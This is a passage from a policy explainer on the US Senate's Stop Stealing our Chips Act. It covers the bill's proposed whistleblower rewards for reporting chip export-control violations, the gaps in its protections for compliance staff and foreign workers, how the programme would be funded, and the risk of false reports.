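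Export fines are large enough to support similar awards. Ten to thirty per cent of the $252.5 million penalty against Applied Materials would be about $25–76 million. Grunewald also cites TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that reportedly made chips for Huawei in likely violation of US rules. TSMC told the US authorities only after a research firm took apart a Huawei chip and traced it to the company. By then, TSMC had shipped millions of the chips. Grunewald estimates that an insider who reported the shipments halfway through could have earned more than $150 million.

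An employee has to weigh a possible award against the risk of losing future earnings. Suppose a compliance officer thinks that reporting carries a 50% chance of losing $1 million in future earnings, and that one report in twenty leads to a fine. The officer would break even with an award of $10 million, since 5% of $10 million equals 50% of $1 million. To pay that award, BIS would have to collect a fine of $100 million if the whistleblower's share were 10%, or about $33 million if it were 30%. Better protection against dismissal would reduce the award needed.

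### What the whistleblower bill offers

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create the programme that Grunewald proposes. Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and held it at the desk, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version by 43 votes to 1, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill is not among the three chip bills that Hindustan Times names as contributing language to the defence bill.

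The Senate's text has these main terms:

| Issue | Provision |
|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Any individual, including foreigners, except federal employees doing their jobs and people on certain sanctions and export blacklists |
| Information | Voluntary, new to the Commerce Department and from the person's own knowledge or analysis |
| Award | 10–30% of the fine that the government collects |
| Anonymity | Available, including through a lawyer, but the department can require a name before it pays |
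| Response | A decision on credibility within 60 days, and updates at least every 90 days |
| Retaliation | A right to sue for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs |

The bill describes a programme for tips that lead to fines or forfeited property, but its award formula counts only fines. If a warehouse worker's tip let agents seize $50 million worth of chips from a firm that then disappeared before it could be fined, the worker could receive nothing. Congress could fix this by also awarding tipsters a share of the value of seized chips, which would reward people for reporting before the chips leave the country.

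Compliance staff face further restrictions. The Commerce Department generally couldn't pay a whistleblower who learned the information as an officer or director of an entity that handles internal reports of lawbreaking. The same would apply to an employee of an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits for the offender. It is unclear how far this second category covers a seller's own compliance team as well as outside firms.

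The restriction has a sensible purpose, because a company needs to trust the people it hires to find problems. But those employees are also the most likely to notice a front company. The bill makes an exception 120 days after the employee tells a supervisor, the chief legal or compliance officer, or the audit committee. The alleged rush of Super Micro servers to China in spring 2025 lasted far less time than that.

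Two exceptions allow faster reporting. One applies if the person reasonably believes the company is obstructing an investigation, and the other if reporting is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". The second makes sense for investment fraud but fits smuggling badly, since everyone in the chain may profit from a diverted server. Congress could replace it with an exception for an illegal shipment that is about to leave.

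The protection from retaliation may also have a gap. It covers people who report violations to their employer, but the bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Secretary. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that similar wording in the SEC's law did not protect an employee who had complained only inside the company. If courts read this bill the same way, a compliance officer who told a supervisor and waited 120 days could be fired during the wait and have no claim under the bill. Given the pressure that compliance staff can face, Congress should explicitly protect internal reports.

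### Funding and follow-up

Grunewald argues that fines would pay for the programme. The median annual total of BIS's penalties since 1996 is $13 million, adjusted for inflation, and he thinks this would be enough to get the programme started. But under the Senate's text, the new fund would receive only fines from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower's information. Until the first of those fines arrived, BIS would have to pay for the programme from its existing budget, and major cases can take years.

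The fund would first pay awards, then the costs of reviewing reports and running the programme. Once the fund had paid all outstanding awards, BIS could spend the rest on other enforcement, but money left at the end of the year would generally go to the Treasury. BIS would therefore find it hard to use the proceeds of one large case to pay investigators for several years.

The 60-day deadline matters because an employee who has risked their job will not want to wait years for a response. If BIS received 500 reports a year and spent ten hours on each, the first review would occupy about three people full-time. Investigating the credible reports would take far more people, and BIS has lost nearly a fifth of its staff.

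Reports would also go to the Commerce Department. Former officials allege that its leaders obstructed chip-smuggling cases, which Lutnick's spokesperson denies. The bill lets the department share reports with law enforcement but doesn't require it to. Sending a copy of every report to the inspector general would make it harder for anyone to quietly ignore a report.

### Staff abroad

Many of the people who could identify a diversion work for small resellers or data centres in Asia. They would qualify for awards whatever their nationality, but fines against their employers may be hard to collect, which Grunewald considers the most serious difficulty with his proposal. If the employer has no American presence, collecting a fine may need help from a foreign government, and a small reseller may not have the money. A whistleblower awarded 30 per cent of a $100 million fine would receive $30 million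 only if the fine were paid in full.

Foreign staff have a better chance of a reward if their information also implicates a large company. For example, a Malaysian warehouse worker who showed that an American server maker knew where its machines were going could earn a share of the server maker's fine. Rewards are therefore particularly useful against complicit sellers with large assets, including foreign companies that depend on American customers or banks.

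The protection against retaliation is weaker abroad. An employee in Kuala Lumpur would have to sue in an American court, which might not have jurisdiction over the employer and could not easily force it to reinstate them. BIS could help by publicising the anonymous route in local languages and explaining that a lawyer can submit the report. The bill allows the department to share a whistleblower's information with foreign police, so BIS would need firm assurances of confidentiality first.

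### False reports

A large reward may tempt some people to invent or exaggerate a violation. Under the bill, a whistleblower must submit information under penalty of perjury to receive an award, and anyone who knowingly lies loses protection against retaliation. BIS could also ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible. These rules should deter most deliberate lies, although the threat of a perjury charge is weaker for someone American prosecutors can't reach. An honest but mistaken report takes up some of BIS's time, and it could delay an innocent customer's shipment if BIS acted before checking it.

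Grunewald argues that a group staging a violation to collect the reward would lose money, because a $10 million fine would bring an award of only $1–3 million. An employee could profit by tricking the employer into breaking the law, but Grunewald knows of no case of this in similar programmes.

A more realistic problem is that an employee might delay reporting. The award grows with the fine, and the maximum fine grows with the value of the shipments, so someone who reports after the first illegal order may earn less than someone who waits until the tenth. Under the bill, the department must consider timeliness when it sets the award, but it can only adjust the award between 10% and 30% of the fine.

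If the potential fine rises from $10 million to $100 million while an employee waits to report, an early report would earn at most $3 million and a late one at least $10 million. Counting seized chips towards the award would reduce the incentive to wait, because an employee who reported early could then be paid for shipments that were stopped before they left.

Grunewald also discusses letting private individuals sue violators themselves and keep part of the penalty. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, such lawsuits produced about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered in 2022. Their main advantage for export controls is that a case could proceed even if BIS lacked the time or its leaders did not want to pursue it. But a Florida judge ruled these lawsuits unconstitutional in 2024, and the ruling was under appeal when Grunewald wrote. A private plaintiff would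 also struggle to obtain records from a reseller in Malaysia, and a public lawsuit could warn smugglers before agents had found the chips.
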